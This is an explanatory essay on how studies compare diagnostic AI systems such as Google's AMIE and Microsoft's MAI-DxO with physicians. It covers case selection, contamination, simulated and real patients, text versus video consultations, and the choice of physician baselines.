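The study by McDuff and colleagues gives good evidence that AMIE beat unassisted internists at these cases, but little evidence about how it would perform in ordinary practice. They call the cases "puzzles", chosen to be challenging, with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer. Other doctors had already examined the patients, run the first tests and condensed the findings into about 1,000 words, whereas a GP meets the patient before any of that has happened.

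Considering common causes first is a good habit for a GP seeing a tired patient, but it can also lower the GP's score, because common causes are seldom the answer in a series known for its difficulty. AMIE was instructed to list at least ten diagnoses and cover as many different possibilities as it could, which suited the series. Because every case ended in a diagnosis, the study cannot show how AMIE or the doctors handle people who have little wrong with them, the group with whom the physician did better in the hypothetical example.

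One argument for testing AI on hard cases, as Microsoft has also done with published ones, is that doctors need help with patients who puzzle them rather than with common colds. The study by McDuff and colleagues gives this some support. Internists listed possible diagnoses, then revised their lists either with AMIE or with only search engines and other ordinary resources. They added the right diagnosis in 73 cases with AMIE and 37 without it, and dropped it in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 without it.

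Rare mistakes can do the most harm, but an ordinary sample of cases contains few of them. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases in which someone had earlier misjudged the urgency. It was right in 91% of them.

The reply justifies testing difficult cases, but the claim then applies only to those cases. Someone has to decide which patients are difficult enough for the AI, and that decision is a large part of a primary care physician's job. If doctors instead used the AI for every tired patient, it would again raise false alarms.

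Selecting for difficulty can also favour the AI. If a panel judges difficulty by what doctors find hard, it removes cases that doctors would have got right and may keep many that an LLM can easily diagnose. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) began with 546 cases from printed Chinese casebooks and kept 67. In the final round, they rejected 53 for not being difficult enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave a correct or useful diagnosis in 76.1% of the remaining cases, against an average of 29.5% for 22 gastroenterologists. Part of this gap arose because the model listed 5.6 diagnoses per case and the doctors 1.4. On the single most likely diagnosis, the model scored 48.9% and the doctors 24.3%.

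### Contamination

A published case and its answer may be in an LLM's training data. The model can then recall the diagnosis without working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Physicians can remember published cases too, but they have read far fewer.

Google's team was able to check the 302 cases for overlap with AMIE's training data. On the 56 cases with no overlap, AMIE's top-10 accuracy was 55.4%, against 34.6% for the unassisted physicians. Its lead was about 21 points on these cases, compared with 25 on the full set. With only 56 cases, the 95% confidence interval around AMIE's 55.4% is about 13 points either way, so memorization may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain most of the lead.

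Researchers outside the company that built a model usually cannot see its training data, so many test it on cases that became public after the data was collected. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 LLMs on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. On cases from after their training, 32 of the 38 scored lower than on the full set, by at most about 4 percentage points. Yan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the risk of contamination is widespread, but a model may also do worse on new cases because its medical knowledge is out of date.

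They tested the second explanation, outdated knowledge, by letting six models look up medical information for cases from January 2026. All six improved. Qwen3-14B, a small model, rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, matching its score on the full set. GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%, still below its 39.2% on the full set. Outdated knowledge seems to matter for some models, but the experiment does not show how much of the remaining drop comes from contamination.

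Researchers can also keep cases unpublished. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, a team released 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. To see how contamination would affect scores, the team built one system that received the public cases and their answers along with each question, and another that was trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. Such a gap would reveal a system that had memorised the public answers, though a slight advantage would be harder to detect. Yang and colleagues used printed casebooks for the same reason and excluded nine cases that they found online. This offers weaker protection, because a company may have trained its model on scanned books that don't appear in search results.

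Rewording a case makes it harder for a model to recognise the text. It doesn't help if the model has memorised the link between an unusual combination of symptoms and its cause, so rewording works best on cases that are also new. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test built from skin disease reports that first became public in 2025 or later, after the training of every model tested. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the reports as vignettes. The rewriting sometimes gave away the answer, and the team removed 457 of the 1,538 candidate questions for this reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the checking, so it may have missed hints that it had put in itself.

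Other tests check directly for memorization. *MedFact* (2025), which uses a set of Chinese medical texts, compared the models' versions of the second half of a text with the original and found almost no overlap. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but a model can remember a fact without remembering its exact wording.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models only the answer choices from medical exam questions and had them reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. Across the 12 models in this analysis, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct than on the rest. The gap was 14.5 points when the models had to answer without seeing the choices. Memorization may not fully explain these gaps, since easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to guess from their choices.

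Even if it were, a gain of 7.4 points on a quarter of the questions would add only about 2 points to the total score, and a gain of 14.5 would add fewer than 4. Contamination on that scale could determine whether an AI or physicians score higher when their scores are close, but it could not produce a 25-point lead. Most of the questions each model answered correctly were ones it could not reconstruct.

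Removing the answer choices made a much larger difference, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may come from questions that have several reasonable answers when no choices are given. But real consultations don't come with four answer choices, so a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how often a model would reach the diagnosis unaided.

### Who is left out

AMIE's consultation study excluded children and psychiatric patients, although anxiety was the most common reason for a visit in the Canadian data. Of the 302 published cases, 33 involved children. AMIE found the right diagnosis in 45.5% of these, its lowest score in the four specialties with published results. The unassisted physicians did so in 22.7%, but they were internists, who mainly treat adults. Only ten of the 302 cases were psychiatric, so AMIE's 70% and the physicians' 50% differ by two cases.

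Even a representative sample may include very few pregnant patients. Pregnancy checks made up 22 of the 2,677 Moldovan consultations, so 100 consecutive patients would include about one such visit. Yet pregnancy affects which drugs are safe and which causes of abdominal pain a doctor must rule out first. To test performance on pregnant patients, researchers have to include extra ones and give them less weight in the overall score. Tu and colleagues had too few obstetric scenarios to judge this performance.

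Vignettes usually have one problem and one answer, but the Beijing GPs recorded an average of 2.51 health problems per consultation. A patient who comes for blood pressure tablets may mention in passing that she has lost weight. A case about either problem alone cannot test whether the doctor or the AI would notice the weight loss while dealing with the blood pressure.

Cases written by clinicians don't show how patients with limited language describe their symptoms, because the clinician puts those symptoms into fluent medical prose. A written vignette would not have revealed AMIE's difficulty with simulated patients who spoke poor English. Using patients' own words only partly solves this problem. Kopka and colleagues sampled posts from Reddit but dropped those with too little detail, those longer than 1,000 characters, and those about someone other than the writer, unless that person was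 an infant. These rules made the test practical, but they excluded people who struggle to describe their symptoms, people who write at length, and most children old enough to talk, whose parents would have written for them.

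## How the AI and the physician get their information

A written case also includes facts that a doctor would otherwise have to think to ask about. Maria Lopez, an invented patient in the video study by Nagda and colleagues, is 38 and has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. She starts by describing the ache, nausea and burping, and says the ache seems worse after she eats. Her script says she has taken ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks because of a sore knee, but the actor mentions this only if asked. Ibuprofen can inflame the stomach lining and Lopez has gastritis, so this fact is more useful than anything in her opening words.

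### Four ways to present the same patient

Researchers could test an AI system or a physician on Lopez in four ways, each more realistic than the one before.

The simplest method is to give the AI and the physician a complete vignette. If ibuprofen caused the patient's stomach problem, for example, the vignette already mentions the drug, and anyone who knows what it does to the stomach has most of the answer. This tests knowledge and reasoning, but it cannot show whether the reader would have asked about medicines or known when to stop asking questions.

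Researchers can instead have a second AI model play Lopez, so that the AI or physician being tested has to draw out the facts. They can do this cheaply and repeat it thousands of times. But a simulated patient has the whole script and understands medical questions. A real patient might leave out the ibuprofen, thinking that a painkiller for a knee has nothing to do with a stomach ache, but a simulated one is unlikely to.

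A patient-actor adds a voice, facial expressions and physical reactions such as wincing. But actors know the script, as they did in AMIE's first study, so consultations with them largely don't test the skill of getting a history from someone who doesn't know what is relevant.

An untrained person may leave out the important symptom, misunderstand a question or ignore good advice. Real patients have tried AMIE, but most studies of untrained people have them read about an illness they do not have.

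### When the model has to ask

CRAFT-MD, a test for medical LLMs, turns written cases into interviews. According to Harvard Medical School, one AI agent plays the patient, another grades the diagnosis, and human experts then review how well the model gathered the relevant information. On four-choice questions, GPT-4 got 82% right from the written cases and about 63% when it had to interview the simulated patient. The three other models in this comparison, all now old, also lost accuracy. The diseases and answer choices were the same in both formats, so most of the loss must have come from facts that the model didn't obtain, or didn't use when they were scattered through a conversation.

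*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) also found that models were less accurate when they received the information in hospital records step by step instead of all at once.

There is much less evidence of this kind on current models. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (2026) extended CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board exam questions and again found that accuracy dropped in conversation. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the models had structured access to clinical data, which suggests that missing information, rather than faulty reasoning, caused part of the drop.

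The video version of AMIE gives some indirect evidence that the drop in accuracy from written cases to conversations can now be small. After talking to actors, it put the right diagnosis first in 91 of 100 cases. Nobody tested it on written versions of those cases, but even a perfect score there would mean a drop of only 9 points, less than half of GPT-4's. This may not hold for an ordinary chatbot talking to a member of the public, because AMIE was built to take medical histories and the actors had rehearsed their answers.

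### The Oxford study

The best evidence on untrained people comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

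Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have. A participant who named any condition on the combined list got credit.

The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group provided 600 responses. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

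| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant afterwards: names a relevant condition | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |
| Model alone: right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant afterwards: right level of care | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most |

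Participants who used their own sources did no worse than LLM users at choosing the level of care, and they did better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34.5% of LLM users named one, this ratio implies that about 48% of the other participants did.

Much of the information got lost, both from participant to model and from model to participant. Averaged over the three models, the share of responses with a relevant condition fell by 26 percentage points when the model talked to a participant instead of working alone, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct,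 so they picked out the right suggestions barely better than chance.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. One match was enough, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why LLM users did worse than people with a search engine, whose answers the team scored the same way.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added any symptoms. One person with a gallstone scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the range of answers. One participant deliberately held back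 details to check the model's suggestions against them later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a minor term in the message, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

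In one scenario, a student has a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Two participants given this scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so GPT-4o had some reason to respond differently. Its advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the three symptoms both participants described also fit meningitis. A competent doctor would have asked how the headache started.

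#### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, much better than the people did. Their answers were far more uniform than people's. Each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario had ten simulated users, and in 26 combinations either all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

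If simulated users are a good stand-in for people, both should do well in the same scenarios. The team fitted a line to the two sets of scores for each model, where a slope of 1 would mean that an extra point for simulated users goes with an extra point for people. The slopes for the level of care were 0.20 to 0.33. Those for naming a condition were −0.17 to −0.01, so the simulation did not help predict which conditions people would miss.

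This is a problem for tests like CRAFT-MD, at least when they are used to predict how members of the public will fare. The simulation reproduced part of the drop, since 60.7% is well below the 94.9% that the models averaged alone. A developer could therefore use simulated patients to find out that a model is bad at asking questions, but a good score with them is weak evidence that the model will do well with real people.

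#### Objections

The models are the easiest part of the study to criticise, because the team collected its data between August and October 2024 and far stronger models have come out since. A model that asks when the headache started would recover some of the information that participants left out. Getting people to recognise and act on the right suggestion may be harder, and their failure to do so accounted for the larger loss. A model's medical knowledge alone did not prevent either loss. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions by itself, but it mentioned a relevant one slightly more often than the others in conversation. Models sometimes scored above 80% on matching exam questions while participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people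 using them will.

The participants were also not ill. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) describes them as "people pretending to be patients". They received £2.25 and had a page of symptoms to read from. Somebody with a real gallstone knows where it hurts without looking it up, and has a better reason to read the reply carefully. But a sick person may be frightened or confused, and has no page setting out the relevant facts in clear English. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. The Science News headline *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* is misleading because the study used ten invented cases.

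The study included no doctors, so it cannot show that chatbots are worse than doctors. A GP answering the same opening messages by text would have started with the same incomplete information. A fair comparison would need participants to consult GPs by chat and then answer the same questions.

Such a comparison would also score what the participant believed at the end, as the Oxford team did, whereas the specialists in AMIE's studies judged AMIE's own list of diagnoses. If the Oxford team had given the models credit for any relevant condition mentioned in the conversation, the scores would have been 66% to 73%, about twice as high. AMIE's success and the chatbots' failure in the Oxford study therefore involve different outcomes as well as different kinds of patient.

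### What typing does to each side

Text chat removes the patient's voice and appearance and rules out a physical examination. Tu and colleagues acknowledged that this may handicap physicians. Nagda and colleagues tested this in a pilot before their main study. Actors playing 20 patients consulted both AMIE and physicians by text, by voice alone and by video. An AI rater then scored each consultation against a checklist of 20 points written for that patient.

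| Score in the pilot | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: taking a history | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE: taking a history | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Physicians: reasoning and diagnosis | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| AMIE: reasoning and diagnosis | 92.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Physicians: overall | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE: overall | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |

Physicians took much better histories when they could speak, while AMIE did equally well either way. AMIE's overall lead was about 17 points by text, 7 by voice and 11 by video, so the use of text may have accounted for a third to more than half of the 17-point lead. The physicians' diagnoses hardly changed, which fits the first study. Having to communicate by text seems to affect how thorough a physician's questions look more than whether the physician reaches the right diagnosis.

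These figures are rough. With 20 patients, the 95% confidence intervals for the physicians' history scores by text and by voice just overlap. The rater was Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models AMIE runs on, and it may have scored AMIE's way of talking too highly. Each actor also played the same patient six times.

Text is the right format for testing what someone gets from a chatbot, because people use chatbots by typing. That is not a reason to make the physician type too, since most patients do not consult their GP that way. To compare the skill of an AI and a physician, researchers should give both the same channel, preferably one that both are used to. If the question is whether a patient would do better with the chatbot or with the usual appointment, each side should work in its usual way, though it may then be impossible to tell whether the skill or the channel made the difference. AMIE's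 first study used text chat for both, which was unfamiliar to the physicians. Its result applies to a service in which doctors answer by chat, and is weaker evidence about a visit to the surgery.

It also matters whether patients believe they are writing to an AI or a physician. In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, Moritz Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe symptoms of common conditions to what they believed was either an AI chatbot or a physician. Those who thought they were writing to an AI gave descriptions that were less useful for judging urgency, according to an LLM-based scoring method validated by physicians. The symptoms were again imaginary. If the effect is real, a blinded study would not show this disadvantage of an openly labelled chatbot. In Bartsch's article for the University of Würzburg, the team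 suggests that developers show users examples of good descriptions and have the AI ask for missing details.

### Photos, ECGs and laboratory reports

Phone users can also send pictures. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in 2026) tested a version of AMIE that could ask for them. According to the preprint, actors playing 105 invented patients chatted with AMIE and with 19 primary care physicians. Depending on the case, the actor could upload photos of a skin problem, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) or a document such as a laboratory report.

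Using images instead of written descriptions removes one way a vignette helps the reader. A written case might mention a ring-shaped rash with a clear centre, which already gives the reader part of the diagnosis. With a photo, the AI or physician has to ask for the picture and then notice the ring. To imitate what patients really send, the team used a phone to photograph half of the ECGs and documents on a computer screen.

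AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, made more accurate diagnoses than the physicians overall (P < 0.001). Specialists also rated it higher on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled the images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures. Both AMIE and the physicians were less accurate when the specialists judged an image to be of poor quality, but AMIE's accuracy fell less.

AMIE's diagnostic lead was statistically significant only for the documents. AMIE also led on skin photos and ECGs, but there may have been too few of each to confirm the difference. Documents are mostly words and numbers, so AMIE's advantage was clearest where it had the least need to interpret a picture. In a separate test with AI-simulated patients, its first diagnosis was right in 98% of the document cases and 28% of the ECG cases, which gives little reason to rely on this version of AMIE for reading ECGs.

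The ratings for handling images partly reflect how much the AI or physician says about the images in the chat. In one consultation, a patient sent photos of an arm. AMIE described what they showed and connected it with what the patient had said earlier. The physician used the photos to reach a diagnosis but never mentioned them in the chat. Patients may well prefer AMIE's approach because it confirms that the right picture arrived, but describing the photos does not show that AMIE saw more in them than the physician did.

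The cases were also neater than real ones. The skin photos and ECGs came from public collections, and the team deliberately chose images that expert labellers had disagreed about. Writers then invented a history for each image so that the two together pointed to one answer. A real patient's history might leave the disagreement unresolved. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the invented history may differ from the patient's real one.

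The underlying model diagnosed the simulated patients much less accurately from the pictures alone than AMIE did with the pictures and a conversation. A study that tests an AI only on medical images therefore leaves out the patient's history, which can decide the diagnosis. AMIE's chat also had gaps, because nobody could hear the patient breathe, watch them walk or ask them to move a painful joint.

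### Consultations by video

The AMIE video study of August 2026 filled some of those gaps. In the main part, 15 professional actors played 100 patients. Each patient consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text and one of ten American primary care physicians by video, in random order. Another 20 primary care physicians rated the consultations. The abstract's figure of "30 primary care physicians" includes both groups, but AMIE's consultations were compared with those of only the first ten.

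In a video consultation, a model that reasons for a long time before each reply cannot hold a natural conversation, so Nagda and colleagues split the work among three components. The first talks to the patient and receives only the last five seconds of video. The second keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a set of goals, such as finding out exactly when the pain started. The third analyzes a longer stretch of video and records signs such as a cough for later use. The second and third run in the background during the conversation. In automated tests, the average delay before a reply was 2.6 seconds.

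AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of the video consultations, compared with 77% for the physicians (P = 0.039). The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 98% of AMIE's consultations and 90% of the physicians', which is not a significant difference. AMIE scored 83% on the 20-point checklists, and the physicians scored 68%. The consultations took about nine minutes for both.

The text version of AMIE scored 75% on the same checklists, higher than the physicians scored when they could see and hear the patient. This is the best evidence so far that the text format does not explain all of AMIE's lead.

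Part of the gap depends on what the checklist scores. AMIE's largest lead, 74% to 47%, was for observing and examining the patient. It routinely coached patients through examinations, such as moving a joint or pressing on their own abdomen, while the physicians often relied on questions. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate by text, where it could see nothing, as by video, so the checklist gave points for examinations that didn't measurably improve them. Nagda and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether such examinations are worth the patient's effort. AMIE also led in the other four areas, by 8 points for taking a history and by 12 to 17 points for reasoning, treatment and communication, so the examinations explain only some of the gap.

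The format was still unusual for the physicians. They had to keep their cameras off, because AMIE had no face and their appearance could have influenced the ratings. The patient actors could not see them nod or look concerned, which may have weakened rapport. The actors rated the physicians higher than AMIE on rapport, but the difference was not statistically significant. Turning the cameras off did not hide which consultations were with AMIE, because its voice sounded synthetic.

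The actors found video easier than text for talking to AMIE, rating ease and convenience at 88% for video and 71% for text. One said it was simpler to show a painful arm movement than to describe it. Some preferred typing for sensitive subjects because nobody nearby could overhear.

AMIE was very poor at detecting some visual signs. In automated tests on short clips, it scored 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can point to a problem in the brain or inner ear. One rater noticed that AMIE missed a patient moving the left knee instead of the right. AMIE could still get a strong overall score because the main study included only signs that an actor can perform, such as a limp or a wince, which ruled out signs like rashes and yellowed skin.

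The scenarios also left out children, pregnancy, skin disease, routine check-ups and follow-up visits for chronic illness. Ten of the 100 patients had a complaint that had already gone away. The team found it hard to represent older patients with several illnesses, partly because it had trouble recruiting older actors. A patient who is hard of hearing or has dementia would be a much tougher test of a system that waits for silence before answering.

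Even a perfect video consultation limits doctors as well as AI. In a clinic, a doctor could press on Maria Lopez's abdomen and feel for rigid muscles, which would suggest something more dangerous than gastritis. On a video call, Lopez would have to press it herself and try to describe what she felt.

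## Which physicians are the baseline, and under what conditions they work

In most comparisons, physicians could not look anything up, call a colleague or ask the patient to come back another day. Researchers set these rules when they design a study. They also decide which doctors to recruit, how many, and how long each gets per case. The baseline is the score those particular doctors get under those rules.

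Physicians' accuracy can depend on whether a study lets them look things up. In Google's test on 302 published cases, internists' lists of possible diagnoses included the right one in about a third of cases when they worked from memory, and in 44.4% when they could use search engines and other ordinary resources.

The 20 physicians in the AMIE study met each patient only once, so they could not follow the common GP practice of waiting to see whether symptoms clear up. Motivation is harder to measure. A doctor seeing an eighth invented patient knows that a mistake will harm nobody, and may try less hard than in the clinic. But doctors who volunteer for a study of diagnosis may be more interested in it than their colleagues.

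### Microsoft's step-by-step test

The baseline in Microsoft's MAI-DxO study changed between two versions of the paper, which makes the effect of these choices especially clear. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's test, which uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, from the same series of hospital conferences that Google had used. Google gave its readers the whole case at once, whereas Microsoft's test starts with two or three sentences, such as a note that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, failing lungs and an abnormal blood count. The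 AI or physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

A separate LLM, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case and answers the requests. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" but gives the result of a named blood test. It doesn't interpret results, and someone must order exactly the right test to get a finding that would settle the diagnosis.

Physicians and AI models often asked for tests that the published case did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which revealed that they were on the wrong track, so the team had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but decided that none of the eight had given away the diagnosis.

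Every request also has a price, since otherwise the best strategy would be to order everything. A round of questions counts as one visit and costs $300. For each test, a program finds the matching American billing code and looks up the price in one large health system's 2023 list. Nori and colleagues accept that the totals are rough and that they leave out things like the patient's travel and the risk of an invasive test.

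MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that can run on different companies' models. It has one LLM play five doctors. The first ranks the likely diagnoses, the second picks tests to distinguish between them, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without these instructions, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With them, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

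The baseline group was 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their requests to the same Gatekeeper. They had no time limit, but the team asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. They were correct in 19.9% of their 764 attempts, and the best physician reached 41%.

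The team told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. This was reasonable, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, and because the team wanted to measure what the doctors themselves knew. But it meant that the 19.9% measured how well generalists diagnose very rare and confusing diseases from memory.

King and Nori also wrote that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". The version that scored 85.5% combined several simulated panels and spent $7,184 per case, more than twice the physicians' $2,963. A cheaper version spent $2,396 and scored 79.9%. The claim is defensible if it refers to cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the expensive version and $14,900 for the physicians. But a reader could easily conclude that a single version was both 85% accurate and cheaper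 per patient than the physicians, which is false.

### What changed in the published version

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026. Microsoft had added a second baseline, physicians who could consult references, and a second set of cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main scores, and DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) adds the costs.

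| Accuracy and average cost per case | 2025 preprint | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | o3 | GPT-5 |
| Model alone | 78.6%, $7,850 | 78.9%, $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9%, $4,735 | 83.2%, $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9%, $2,396 | 80.9%, $2,241 |
| Physicians without references | 19.9%, $2,963 | 22% |
| Physicians with references | – | 36%, $4,725 |
| Emergency cases: MAI-DxO | – | 80% |
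| Emergency cases: physicians | – | 47% |

When physicians could use textbooks and the internet, their accuracy rose from 22% to 36%, and MAI-DxO's lead over them fell from 61 percentage points to 47. In 2025, the headline result was that the system was four times as accurate as physicians. In October 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate. The AI had become slightly better in the meantime, so the whole drop came from the physicians' higher baseline score.

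Even with references, a large gap remained. The team had originally worried that physicians would find the published cases while searching. If some did, 36% overstates how well the physicians could diagnose a new patient of this kind.

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the underlying models. GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short, simple prompt, more than twice the score of the physicians with references. MAI-DxO's instructions added about four points and cut the cost by roughly $3,000 per case. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, they made a larger difference for some other models. On the hard cases, they raised GPT-5.5's score from 72% to almost 87% and that of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without them.

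The physicians did much better on the 325 emergency cases, which are more typical of what doctors see, but MAI-DxO still led by 33 points. This is stronger evidence about ordinary medicine than the result on the journal's puzzles. However, Lapid describes the cases as coming from a database of emergency room admissions, and few of a GP's patients are ill enough for an emergency room admission.

The physicians' 47% does not measure how well doctors diagnose emergencies in general. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study in which physicians gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 55% of emergency cases and an OpenAI model did so in 67%. The two studies used different models, cases and physicians, so nobody can say how much of the difference between the AI's 12-point lead here and its 33-point lead in the other study comes from the baseline.

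### Were the generalists doing their own job?

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised the preprint for denying physicians access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which they called "core resources that define contemporary medical practice". They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

The small number of physicians cannot explain the gap. Their 764 diagnoses were not independent, since each physician made about 36 of them. But even if the diagnoses were only as informative as 21 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval around the physicians' 19.9% would extend about 17 points either way, and its upper end of 37% is far below MAI-DxO's 80%. The small number matters more for how well the physicians represent generalists. The 21 recruits came from two countries and were not a random sample, though a larger group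 recruited the same way would not be one either.

The complaint about resources was stronger, and Microsoft partly answered it by testing physicians with references, though these physicians still had no colleagues to ask. Nori and colleagues had called their physician results a "first-order approximation" and conceded that generalists might refer such patients to specialists. In their example, a primary care physician first suspects cancer and sends the patient to an oncologist for advanced tests.

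This concession matters because Microsoft's test does not allow referral, so a GP gets no credit for what could be a generalist's best decision for many of these patients. In practice, a GP who suspects cancer does the job well by getting the patient to an oncologist that week, but in the test the GP has to name the cancer, which requires knowing which specialised test would confirm it.

Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could be expected to master so many fields, and that frontier models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. They ask whether models should be compared with individual physicians or with a hospital's whole team. That is a fair question, but these cases cannot answer it, because the journal could publish them only after somebody had worked out the diagnosis, usually after a long investigation by the hospital's doctors. Because unsolved cases are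 excluded, a team's record on the published ones is close to perfect. To compare an AI with a team, researchers would need to follow new patients whose diagnosis nobody yet knows, including those who never get one.

It still makes sense to test generalists on hard cases, because patients with rare diseases usually see a generalist first and may wait a long time before anyone thinks of the right specialist. An AI that suggests the disease at the first visit could shorten that wait. Microsoft's result is some evidence that current models could make such suggestions, but not that they are better at a GP's job, because the GPs in the study were not doing their usual work.

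Microsoft's next study will use a more natural baseline. Сизов reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will get their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This time the doctors will be able to examine the patients and ask colleagues, while the AI will have only what patients tell it.

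### When the job is designed for the AI

Google's g-AMIE study placed physicians in a role that hardly exists outside the study. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It writes up the history with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician then reviews and edits all of this and decides what to send. A licensed doctor therefore remains responsible for the decision but doesn't have to be present during the interview.

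The control groups worked under the same restrictions. One consisted of primary care physicians, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training than physicians and often see patients under supervision. Across 60 scenarios with patient-actors, g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries, and proposed better diagnoses and plans than both groups. Decisions made after a physician's review were also better when g-AMIE had done the interview.

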